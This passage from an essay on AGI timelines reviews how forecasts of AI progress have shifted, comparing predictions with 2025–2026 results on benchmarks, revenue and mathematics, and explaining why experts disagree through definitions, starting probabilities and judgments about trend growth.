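Recent forecasts break that pattern, because many of the predicted dates have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in AI Impacts' survey became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that Metaculus forecasts have gone from about 50 years away to about five. Such large changes are a reason for caution, since they show how uncertain the earlier dates were and how easily the current ones could change.

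Optimists have continued to predict advances too early. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, so even at Anthropic the prediction was at least eight months late. It was still much closer than a sceptic who dismissed it as hype would have expected.

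Over the last two years, forecasts that were too pessimistic about AI progress have missed by more than those that were too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most, was that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

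Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed independent technical checks, but mathematicians have yet to work through it and the institute that awards the prize has not accepted it. If either result holds up, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

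But these are mostly forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where AI has done especially well. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. A person can underestimate test scores and still be right that AGI is far away. Todd also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18. Applying this rule to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would give two to nine years, but nobody has tested it over such long periods or on anything as broad as AGI.

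### Same facts, different decades

Differences in definitions and in how the question is worded explain some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift a survey's median by 10 to 15 years. Hanson noticed that researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, and took this as a sign that neither answer was reliable. Slow adoption would hardly explain the survey's 69-year gap, even if employers took decades to adopt a machine that already existed.

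Experts who agree on a definition of AGI can still start from different probabilities. Suppose Ann starts with the outside view's 12% for AGI within ten years, while Bob starts with 60% because he trusts the trends. They then see a result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't. Ann should move to 29% and Bob to 82%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 48 to 53 percentage points. Only much stronger evidence, or an argument about where to start, would bring their estimates close together.

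They may also disagree about how much a particular gap matters. Someone who thinks lasting learning on the job is a minor engineering problem will see AGI as a few years away, while someone who thinks it requires a new method will treat rapid gains in mathematics as weak evidence about the date. The forum sceptic argued that even a suitable new method could hardly be developed into AGI within seven years. Critics replied that in 2018 few people would have believed what language models could do seven years later, and the sceptic answered that AGI had not arrived in those seven years either.

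Forecasts with different median dates can still partly agree. The 2023 survey that gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. His view seems sceptical compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast, but extremely optimistic compared with the expert panel's.

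Small differences in judgment about a trend's growth rate can produce large differences in forecast dates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). After METR's report, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds so much had failed to take earlier evidence seriously, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months. He also worries that some of them have now overcorrected.
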